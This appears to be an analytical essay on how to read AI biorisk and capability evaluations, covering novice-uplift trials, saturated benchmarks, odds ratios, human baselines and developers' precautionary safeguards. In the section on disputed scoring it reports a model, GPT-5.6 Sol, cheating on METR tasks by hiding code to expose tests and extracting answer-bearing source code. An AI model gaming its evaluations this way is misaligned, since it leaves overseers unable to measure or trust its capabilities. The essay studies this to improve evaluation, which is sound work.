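The most direct reading is that the mid-2025 models helped novices a little. Active Site takes this view, saying that the data give "some confidence" that there was no large effect, but that measuring the effect precisely would require a larger sample. The evidence from the individual tasks supports this reading if "large" means a gain of more than about seven points.

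The trial was too small to establish much about the ratio, but that isn't a reason to dismiss all its results. Informed people had disagreed about whether 8% or 30% of novices could do this work with only the internet. The trial largely settled that disagreement and gave future studies a baseline.

Others argue that the result is out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on molecular cloning, which begins with choosing materials, a step people can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that a lack of practical skill had stopped most of the others.

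The notebooks suggested a different explanation. Many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and they report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

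This is good evidence that poor advice was an important obstacle in 2025, but weaker evidence that novices would do much better today. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more capable, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41% suggests. A correct answer from a newer model also does not show that a novice would ask the right question or follow the advice. Only another trial can test that, and trials are slow. Righetti notes in a post for METR that developers released four new frontier models while this trial was running.

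Finally, the trial may have studied the wrong people. Righetti points out that it directly addresses only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one problem might gain much more from a model, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer. Past attackers also had more training than these participants. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example. But novices far outnumber experts, so a small benefit to novices could still matter. The trial included no experts, so it cannot settle this argument.

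Even for novices, the test was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they had only eight weeks and could not ask other people for help. In the AI group, 40% never showed a model a picture, although pictures might have helped with problems in the laboratory. More skilled users might have got more useful help from the same models.

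Hong and colleagues looked for evidence of this last possibility by checking whether people who used the models more did better at cell culture. They write that heavier users "did not perform better", which they take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But they estimated that heavier use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. That result is consistent with both no link and a strong one, so it is inconclusive, although the discussion in this otherwise careful paper treats it as a null.

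### Saturated tests

Although more participants would have made the Active Site trial more informative, a larger sample would not help with a saturated test. If a model answers 95% of 1,000 troubleshooting questions correctly, evaluators know its score to within about 1.5 percentage points, but they still don't know whether it could guide a novice through real work.

For several years, until early 2025, developers could point to biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. According to Righetti, OpenAI's o3 then beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Many benchmarks, he writes, "could no longer give a clear 'no' on risk". One of them was LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research. Anthropic had used it to rule out dangerous capabilities and later said it no longer served that purpose.

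The Active Site trial shows that a high score on such a test does not confirm a dangerous capability either. The researchers chose their models partly for their scores on benchmarks of protocol troubleshooting, virology and cloning, yet the AI group did slightly worse at cloning than the internet group. One possible reason is that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, which few novices could match when asking a model for help.

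Evaluators can respond by writing harder questions. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, tests whether a model can find an error that experts have planted in a laboratory protocol. Some of the protocols are unpublished, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. Other tasks require a complete plan for a cloning project, which is closer to what the novices in the trial needed. Models can fail these harder tasks, so a reassuring result is possible again. But developers' models now seem to master most benchmarks within months, so the reassurance may not last long.

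Righetti proposes running a large human trial perhaps twice a year. Developers would still test every new model on benchmarks, which are quick, and would use the latest trial to interpret the scores. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. If the weights are public, a worrying trial result would come too late.

### Disputed scoring

A result can also be inconclusive because evaluators cannot agree on what counts as a success. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of work for a skilled human. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In some tasks it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests METR would use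 to mark them, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

If a model took a shortcut, counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, because it might also have been able to do the task without one. Counting the run as a success may overstate its ability, since some shortcuts exist only because of faults in the test. Leaving such runs out removes most of the evidence about long tasks, and the interval then stretches to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

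The choice of method changes how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours it is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both. More runs of the same tasks would narrow each method's interval but would not make the three estimates agree. That would require METR to fix the faults Sol exploited or reword the instructions, since it believes the wording also affects how often models cheat.

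Before the test, METR had a rule that counted cheating as failure. It could have reported only the 11.3 hours this rule produced, but it published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Fixing a scoring rule in advance prevents evaluators from choosing the result they like, but the rule may still not suit a model that behaves unexpectedly.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak evidence here, because the test was meant to detect dangerous jumps, which would depart from the trend. The conclusion is still plausible, since the threshold is so high that rough evidence may be enough to show a model is well below it. But it is an expert judgement rather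 than a rule-out result from the time-horizon test.

Readers also have to trust both organisations to some extent. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response, but it warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Acting before the question is settled

A developer with an inconclusive result still has to decide how to release its model. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times applied the safeguards for a threshold without having shown that the model had crossed it, a practice called precautionary activation.

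In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which are stricter measures against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule out that it did, as it had for all its earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first release treated as High in that field.

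These decisions moved the burden of proof. Under the older practice, developers added safeguards when tests showed that a model was dangerous, so an inconclusive result changed nothing. Under precautionary activation, developers add safeguards unless tests show that the model is safe enough, which means they also add them when the result is inconclusive.

The main argument for using safeguards after an inconclusive result is that leaving them off a dangerous model would do much more harm than adding them to a safe one. Suppose safeguards cost a developer 1 unit, a dangerous model without them would cause an expected loss of 100, and the safeguards would prevent half of that loss. The safeguards are then worth using if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%. An inconclusive result will rarely bring the probability below that threshold.

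Another argument for acting before the danger is proven is that trials and safeguards both take a long time. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, while a developer may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti estimates that recent filters for weapons-related requests took teams of engineers months to develop. A developer that waits for proof may therefore have to choose between delaying a dangerous model and releasing it without adequate safeguards. Starting early also lets a developer find faults in its safeguards while the danger is still uncertain.

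However, safeguards hinder people who have done nothing wrong. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions also blocks some questions from students, doctors and researchers, and those refusals do more harm as models become more useful to science. Righetti, who favours early safeguards, accepts this drawback but expects practice and customer feedback to reduce it.

Precaution can also make a threshold less informative. If OpenAI calls a model "High", outsiders need to know whether tests showed the capability or only failed to rule it out. A developer that has already applied the safeguards has less reason to pay for the study that would answer the question. Precaution also protects people only as well as the safeguards do. It is not a solution for a model with public weights, because users can remove most of the restrictions.

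The Active Site trial offers a partial check on one of these decisions. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 without its filters, among other models, and Anthropic's threshold concerned people with only basic technical training. The AI group did no better, but the trial ruled out only a gain of more than about seven points in a simplified version of the work. The precaution may still have been necessary, since Anthropic might reasonably want protection against a smaller gain for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Anthropic also had to decide nine months before Hong and colleagues published their results, when most forecasters expected the models to help much more.

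The trial does support the narrower criticism that a developer should say what evidence would lead it to remove the safeguards. Otherwise a temporary measure can become permanent just because nobody can prove that it is unnecessary. Proving that would take a large trial. If 6% of novices succeeded with or without a model, researchers would need about 490 people in each group for a 95% chance of ruling out a gain of five percentage points. That is more than six times the size of the Active Site trial, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the results came in.

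## Large relative gains when most attempts still fail

A study can show convincingly that a model helps people and still leave open whether the help matters. The share of novices who complete a task quadruples whether it rises from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%, but at 4% almost all of them still fail.

| | From 1% to 4% | From 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | 3 points | 60 points |
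| Ratio of odds (chance of success ÷ chance of failure) | 4.1 | 16 |
| People who must use the model for one extra success | 33 | 1.7 |
| 95% interval for the ratio of success rates, with 100 people per group | 0.5 to 35 | 2.7 to 6.0 |

A ratio is hard to measure when few people succeed without the model. If each group has 100 people, and one succeeds without the model and four succeed with it, the ratio is four. One more success in the group without the model would cut the ratio to two, but would only reduce the difference from three percentage points to two. A ratio also has a ceiling. If 25% of people succeed without a model, a model can at most quadruple their success rate.

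### A "4.16-fold" gain on biology tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, comparing those who could use language models with those who had only the internet. They report that the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Novice Uplift*, a commentary on the study, objects that accuracy was only about 5% without models and 17% with them.

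Both accuracies are in the paper, but 17 divided by 5 is 3.4. The 4.16 is almost certainly a ratio of odds, because Zhang and colleagues label its interval an odds-ratio interval. At an accuracy of 5%, the odds of a correct answer are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or 18%. The small gap between this and the reported "over 17%" is probably due to rounding, since a starting accuracy of 4.8% would give 17.3%. In general, if p₀ is the accuracy without the model and OR is the odds ratio, the accuracy with the model is:

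p₁ = (OR × p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

The novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, and "4.16 times" overstates this by roughly a fifth. The error would be much larger if baseline accuracy were higher. If it were 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean 81% accuracy with models, only 1.6 times as high.

If we treat the 5% as exact, the paper's interval puts accuracy with models between 12% and 27%, a gain of 7 to 22 percentage points. The models clearly help, but for someone who cares only about gains of at least 10 points, the study does not settle whether they help enough.

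### Many questions, few people

Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the coding and long-form tasks. Each usually did one task, either with or without models.

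The written questions came from a pool of 206, but ten people are a small sample of novices, however many questions they answer. Some participants, though novices in biology, had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

Zhang and colleagues give the scores of both groups for several of the tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
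| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

The Virology Capabilities Test has the largest ratio in the table but the smallest of the three gains in points. Its ratio is high partly because participants had to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. A person who guessed on five statements would be right about 3% of the time, so the internet group's 5% may be little better than guessing. When the baseline score is near chance, the ratio depends heavily on how hard the test is to guess. The models did help, though, since the novices who used them also did better on a measure that gave credit for partly correct answers.

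The commentary's description of absolute competence as low also needs some qualification, because an absolute rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are. A score of 28% is higher than the experts' average of 22% on the same test, and novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

The novices often scored lower with models than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25% with models, while models alone scored 49%. On questions from LAB-Bench, the figures were 42% and 61%. Many novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which answer to trust when models disagreed. Many would have scored higher if they had accepted the best model's answer. The 17% may therefore rise as people learn to use models better, even if the models do not improve. On Humanity's Last Exam, a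 set of very hard questions from many fields, the novices scored 28% with models, higher than the best model's 21% alone.

The models did not help with Long-Form Virology, which the commentary considers the only task set with a plausible link to misuse. That view is too strict, since two of the other tests cover practical work with viruses and human pathogens. The result is also hard to interpret because the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, which a model might otherwise have helped them find. On another ABC-Bench task, "Evasion", both groups scored zero, so there was no ratio to report.

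### Anthropic's weapons-planning trial

Anthropic used ratios to set its thresholds in a trial described in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use one of the Claude models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

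| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 38 points |

These scores measure the quality of the plans, not the share of people who succeeded. Opus 4 improved the average plan a great deal, but every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude. Ten people are too few to rule out occasional success. Even if all ten fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%.

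Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that a fivefold gain, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, while a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that a fivefold gain over the internet group's score of 25% would be 125%. They could not tell whether such a score was possible, because Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or the range of scores.

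The alternative threshold has the same problem if "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, because a model would have to raise the average from 25% to 105%. The two thresholds coincide when the internet group scores 20%, since a fivefold gain and an 80-point gain would then both require a score of 100%. If that group scores any higher, no model could reach either threshold. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* calls the threshold for this trial "absurd".

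Anthropic argues that written plans are a much weaker proxy than real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. It described using a similar ratio for the planning trial as conservative. But the two ratios aren't comparable, because a real attacker's chance of success might rise fivefold from 1% to 5%, while a plan that already earns 25% of the marks cannot score five times as high. Applying the same ratio to plans was not conservative, because it made the upper threshold harder to reach.

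The lower threshold of 2.8 was at least reachable, but a model could raise the average plan's score from 25% to 70% and still count as an acceptable risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic judged close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. The small sample supports that caution. If each group had nine people and the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the threshold. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider. Ho and Berg, despite their criticisms, considered the precaution largely justified.

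IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank report on company safety policies, argues that developers should define thresholds as an absolute risk above a baseline, such as a 0.01-percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI. Such a threshold would be much closer to what people care about, but a developer would need to know how a better plan changes the chance of a successful attack. Anthropic acknowledged it was unsure of this and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

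Small samples are still a problem in newer evaluations. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, much of Anthropic's assessment of that model's chemical and biological risk relied on tests with people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts.

### When a low success rate is enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

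| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |

Someone who can try ten times has a good chance of succeeding even if 90% of attempts fail. If the success rate per attempt rises from 1% to 4%, the chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts becomes about 2.2 times as high, rather than 4 times, but the difference grows from 3 percentage points to 48.

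This arithmetic applies most directly to cyberattacks, where a program can make many attempts with little effort and the attacker can see whether one has worked. So Anthropic reported the Claude 4 models' cyber results as success in at least one of 30 attempts. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but would have scored 81% if Anthropic had taken its best answer to each question from 30 attempts. Anthropic considered the average more faithful here, because a malicious user could not tell which answers were correct.

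Zhang and colleagues' data support that choice. When participants with models were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. A novice who gets ten answers, one of them correct, and picks at random still has a 10% chance of success.

Repeated attempts also don't help with a task that a model or its user can never solve. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the internet group's scores barely improved over time, which suggests that people who were stuck tended to stay stuck.

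A low success rate also matters if many people try. If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of success and a model raises it to 4%, the expected number of successes rises by 30, from 10 to 40. If only 20 people try and the model raises their chance from 20% to 80%, the expected number rises by only 12, from 4 to 16, even though the gain in percentage points is larger.

If a harm is severe enough, even one success is too many. Suppose the annual chance of an attack that kills a million people is 0.01%, and models quadruple it. The chance is still only 0.04%, but the expected number of deaths rises by 300 a year. This is the best argument for taking ratios seriously. But it works only if the ratio applies to the whole path to harm, and Zhang and colleagues measured their ratio on test questions.

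### When a fourfold gain changes little

If an attack requires five independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds only about 3% of the time. Suppose one of those steps instead succeeds 10% of the time, and a model raises that to 40%. Both the step and the whole attack become four times as likely to succeed, but the step's chance rises by 30 percentage points while the attack's rises by less than two, from 0.6% to 2.5%.

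Help with every step is a greater concern because the gains multiply. If a model raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 80%, the chance of completing them all rises from 3% to 33%. Success becomes 1.6 times as likely at each step but more than ten times as likely for the whole attack, so an evaluator who tested only one step could easily dismiss the model.

The chance of completing a chain also depends on whether the attacker can repeat a failed step. With three independent attempts at each of the five steps, a 50% chance of success per attempt gives an 87.5% chance per step and a 51% chance for the whole chain. The 3% figure applies only if one failure ends the project. That may be true when a failure alerts the police, but it is less plausible when a laboratory procedure fails.

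Failures can be expensive as well. McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical group has $15,000. If each attempt costs $5,000 and succeeds 10% of the time, the group can try three times and has a 27% chance of at least one success. Detection limits attackers too. If an attacker keeps trying until they succeed or get caught, and each failure leads to capture with probability c, the chance of eventual success is:

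p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × c)

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the police catch the attacker after any given failure with 5% probability, an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are caught has a 69% chance of succeeding. If the chance of being caught after each failure is 50%, this falls to 18%.

People may also be stopped by an obstacle other than the one the model helps with. The Active Site trial, for example, found no clear gain in laboratory work. Ho and Berg report sceptics' argument that making a biological weapon requires hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and that written tests don't adequately measure either. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, and a model raises their chance of solving a design problem from 5% to 17%, so that the number who solve it rises from 50 to 170. If only ten of the 1,000 have a suitable laboratory, the number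 who can use their solution rises from 0.5 to 1.7 on average.

Ho and Berg think these objections have some merit but do not rule out the danger. Many people already have access to laboratories, and expert virologists do not seem to regard hands-on skill as much more important than other obstacles. The model's safeguards are another possible obstacle. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with models did not report difficulty getting past them. But according to the commentary, most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards. The figure also comes from notes participants wrote after each task, and safeguards were not among the suggested topics, so it is weak evidence that real attackers would have no trouble.

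### Why one success in ten used to count as a pass

Anthropic once treated even a low success rate as a warning. For Claude 3, a model family from 2024, its threshold for autonomous replication was passing at least half of a set of tasks, and one success in ten attempts was enough to pass a task. A model could therefore reach the threshold while failing the great majority of its attempts.

Anthropic expected such a model to be easy to improve, so the rule would make sense even if users tried only once or could not recognise a success. It was a forecast of what the same model might do with better prompts, tools or training. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's cyber test rose from 2% to 71% once researchers gave it suitable tools.

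The rule also suited Anthropic's general approach. Its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* was meant to set test thresholds slightly below the level of real concern. Anthropic aimed for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute and planned to test after every fourfold increase. Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in training methods. If both figures were right, a model that fell just below the threshold in one round of tests would not become dangerous before the next.

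However, one success in ten attempts is a noisy way to detect a 10% success rate. A model with a true rate of 10% will fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, while one with a true rate of 5% will succeed at least once 40% of the time. A model with the same success rate on every task would pass half of them on average if that rate were just under 7%. The rule is also useless for multiple-choice questions, because someone who guesses among four options will get at least one right answer in ten attempts 94% of the time.

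IAPS objects that it is difficult to say what such a threshold means for society. That is true, and it would be a serious weakness if the threshold were meant to prove danger. It matters less for an early warning, which only has to prompt a closer look before the danger arrives. A developer still needs to check how easily the success rate can be improved, because the rule depends on the assumption that improvement is easy.

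Anthropic continued to use low thresholds for some tests. For one METR software task, it set the threshold at a 20% success rate. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both passed despite failing more than two thirds of the time. Anthropic concluded that the task could no longer rule out the capability it tested for.

### From a ratio to a decision

Whether a relative gain calls for action depends on four questions: from what base, to what level, on which obstacle, and for how many actors? A rough formula brings them together:

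extra successes = N × q × (p₁ − p₀)

N is the number of people who try, q is each person's chance of getting past every other obstacle, and p₀ and p₁ are each person's chances of getting past the tested obstacle without and with the model. If people can make several attempts, p₀ and p₁ should be their chances of succeeding at least once. The formula assumes that the model doesn't change N or q, so a developer needs a higher estimate if the model also attracts new attackers or helps with other steps.

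A good uplift study can estimate p₀ and p₁. The other two numbers have to come from the threat model, and they can easily matter more. Suppose a government would accept no more than 0.01 extra successful attacks a year, or one in a century. If 100 people try each year and each has a 1% chance of getting past the other obstacles, the largest acceptable gain is one percentage point. A rise from 1% to 4% is then three times that limit. If only ten people try and each has a 0.1% chance, even a rise from 20% to 80% is acceptable.

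## Why beating a baseline or another model is not enough

Uplift studies take months, so developers usually test a model by itself and compare its score with a baseline. The comparison shows which score is higher, but readers can't learn anything about danger from it unless they also know how the baseline relates to the harm.

### What each baseline can show

Random guessing is the weakest baseline, yielding 25% on average on 200 questions with four options each. A score above about 31% on such a test is unlikely to be luck. A model that scores 32% therefore shows some knowledge of the subject but still gets about two-thirds of the questions wrong. A score no better than chance is more useful, because a model that can't beat guessing after evaluators have tried hard to elicit its best performance probably lacks the knowledge. Open-ended tasks have no guessing rate, so evaluators have to create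 another baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, uses a deliberately weak submission that any serious attempt should beat.

If a model outscores novices who have the internet, novices could learn something from it. But they may not succeed in doing so. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using models often scored lower than the models alone. A model's own score is therefore a poor estimate of what a novice could do with its help, but developers sometimes use it that way. In a 2025 test of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic tested the model alone as a substitute for testing a novice using the model.

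A model that beats experts can give better answers to those questions than most of the people an attacker might consult, which matters for any threat model in which expert advice is hard to get. How high the threshold is set also matters. Anthropic's threshold for the 33 questions was to match or beat experts on more than 80% of them. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17, about half, which Anthropic called well below the threshold. But an expert compared with equally good colleagues would also win about half the time. A model could match a specialist's knowledge of biological weapons and still seem far from the threshold, which is probably why Stein-Perlman calls the threshold absurd. Anthropic put little trust in the results because human graders had marked the answers inconsistently.

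A rule that a model must match people at everything can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's threshold was human-level performance on each of four sets of LAB-Bench questions. Opus 4 reached that level on three sets but fell well short on the fourth, which tests whether a model can interpret scientific figures. A user with some scientific training could interpret the figures and leave the rest to the model.

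Comparing a model with its predecessor shows only the direction of change. Anthropic had no human baseline for its creative biology questions, though SecureBio, which wrote them, expected experts to score about 10%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 41%. Anthropic still took Sonnet 4's 37% and Opus 4's 45% as evidence against danger because they were close to Sonnet 3.7's score, but only as weak evidence. It warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which small changes hide that a model has crossed an important threshold. McCaslin and colleagues call this problem "ratcheting".

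### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known expert comparison in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. Virologists with PhD-level training wrote and checked the questions, and tried to ensure that the answers couldn't be found with a web search. According to *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the test, experts averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, scored 43.8%. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

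These results show that the models have practical knowledge of virology, but not that anyone can complete laboratory work with a model's help. The person who writes a test question has already chosen which details of the failed experiment to mention. In a laboratory, the user has to notice those details, describe them to the model and carry out the advice by hand. The test also leaves out openly hazardous material. In the Active Site trial, novices with mid-2025 models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them.

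The test's creators think the knowledge is enough to justify restrictions. They argue for treating expert-level help with such methods as a dual-use technology in its own right, one with both beneficial and harmful uses. They recommend keeping it out of public AI systems and giving access to researchers at institutions with suitable safety procedures. The AI company xAI added safeguards in response. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author, told TIME that the results made him a "little nervous" because almost anyone could now consult a non-judgmental AI virology expert.

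Their argument is stronger for people who already have some laboratory skill than for complete novices, but the VCT score is the same for both groups.

### How human baselines go wrong

To interpret a claim that a model beat experts, readers need to know who the experts were, how many took part and how hard they tried. OpenAI, for example, compared its models with 19 PhD scientists on a test of laboratory protocols. Even if a model had beaten all 19, up to about 15% of such scientists might still be able to beat it (the 95% upper confidence bound), assuming the 19 were typical.

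Individual experts' scores can be very noisy because few people have time to take a whole test. On the VCT, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, according to Zhang and colleagues, so all 322 questions would have taken 80 to 161 hours. SecureBio therefore often gives experts only some of the questions. On World Class Biology, a test of very rare knowledge, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert except one, who had answered just two questions. Someone who usually gets half of such questions right has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a model's losing to that expert, or beating them, would be weak evidence of how it compares with experts.

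The word "expert" also covers people with very different knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented panel of 15 specialists who average 62% on a test. Its microbiologists score 71% on questions about modifying pathogens but 58% on questions about delivery. A model that scored 65% overall would beat the panel's average but might know less than the microbiologists about their own subject. The VCT avoided much of this problem by comparing o3 with each virologist on questions in that person's speciality.

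People also do worse when they have little time or little reason to try. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks, recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, including at least one year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours for each task and received $200 for finishing it. Since the pay did not depend on quality, a biologist could earn more per hour by hurrying. The researchers did guard against secret use of AI by taking screenshots and comparing the biologists' answers with answers from models.

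*TasteVal* uses a stronger baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the tasks and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The researchers had the same time, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two people attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, which sets a much higher bar than an average expert's score. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts is typically about 0.56 standard deviations above the average, and the best of five about 1.16, so the baseline rises with the number of people the evaluators can afford to hire for each task.

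A short time limit may favour the model. *ALE-Bench* (2025), which uses contests in algorithm design, found that models usually performed better in short contests than in long ones. One model, o4-mini-high, had a rating in the top 11.8% of human contestants, but the researchers thought this overstated its ability because the rating system rewards high scores without penalising low ones. If short time limits also favour models in biology, a model might beat a virologist who has 30 minutes but lose to one who has a month, which a real attacker could well have.

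Unequal time limits can also distort comparisons between people. The novices who outscored experts in Zhang and colleagues' study had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so some of their advantage may have come from working longer rather than from the models. It is hard to estimate how much, because the 13-hour figure does not apply to every test in the comparison.

McCaslin and colleagues point out that a baseline from poorly motivated people may be too low and make a model look more dangerous than it is. This bias seriously weakens evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. It matters less if a developer wants to rule danger out, because a model that loses even to poorly motivated experts is probably well below expert level. A baseline set by the best of many experts has the opposite bias and could make a dangerous model look safe.

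### What o3's scores took away

The choice of baseline is central to a dispute about o3. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* compared o3 with people on three biology tests.

| Test | Human scores | o3's position |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, one correct option per question | Average 40% | Above the average |
| Protocol troubleshooting, 108 open-ended questions | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below the consensus; only a version that could browse the web and did not refuse beat the median |
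| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |

Stein-Perlman said that in these results the model matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on all three tests. That overstates o3's performance on the protocol questions, where most versions did worse than the median expert. On the tacit-knowledge questions, o3 beat at least four in five individual experts but not the experts' consensus. An attacker who might otherwise consult one scientist can already gain from a model that beats most scientists. The consensus is a better comparison for an attacker who can assemble a panel.

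On a fourth test, which had no human baseline in the system card, versions without refusals could bring together information about every stage of making a biological threat. OpenAI said this test was "reaching saturation". It concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully, but placed o3 below its "High" threshold.

OpenAI gave one reason for limited concern, that the experts o3 could help already knew a great deal. But the High threshold is about novices, and OpenAI did not explain what still kept o3 from helping novices enough to meet it, or what score would have changed its decision. Stein-Perlman objects that the results seem to suggest a dangerous capability and certainly don't rule one out.

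This objection is sound even if o3 was harmless. Once a model matches experts at troubleshooting on paper, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it falls short of them. Passing such a test doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but the developer needs a different argument for safety, such as evidence that novices would still fail for lack of practical skill. OpenAI could have made that argument in the system card, but the trial that might have supported it had not yet taken place.

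### Why Sonnet 4 was not safe just because Opus 4 was stronger

A ranking shows the order of the scores but not their size. Suppose models are dangerous if they score 50% or more on some test. Three models that score 10%, 20% and 30% have the same ranking as three that score 60%, 70% and 80%, but only the models in the second group are dangerous.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons-related use and Claude Sonnet 4 without them, based partly on how the two models ranked against each other. Sonnet 4 was usually weaker. On two long virology tasks, with five attempts, it scored 0.55 and 0.635, while Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72. But the two models tied on the 33 questions about biological weapons, and both beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

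Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic kept pointing out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which did not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous capabilities. The comparison would have been reassuring if Anthropic had shown that Opus 4 was safe without extra protections, but Anthropic had added those protections because it could no longer rule out the danger. If Opus 4 was far above the threshold, a somewhat weaker model could be above it too.

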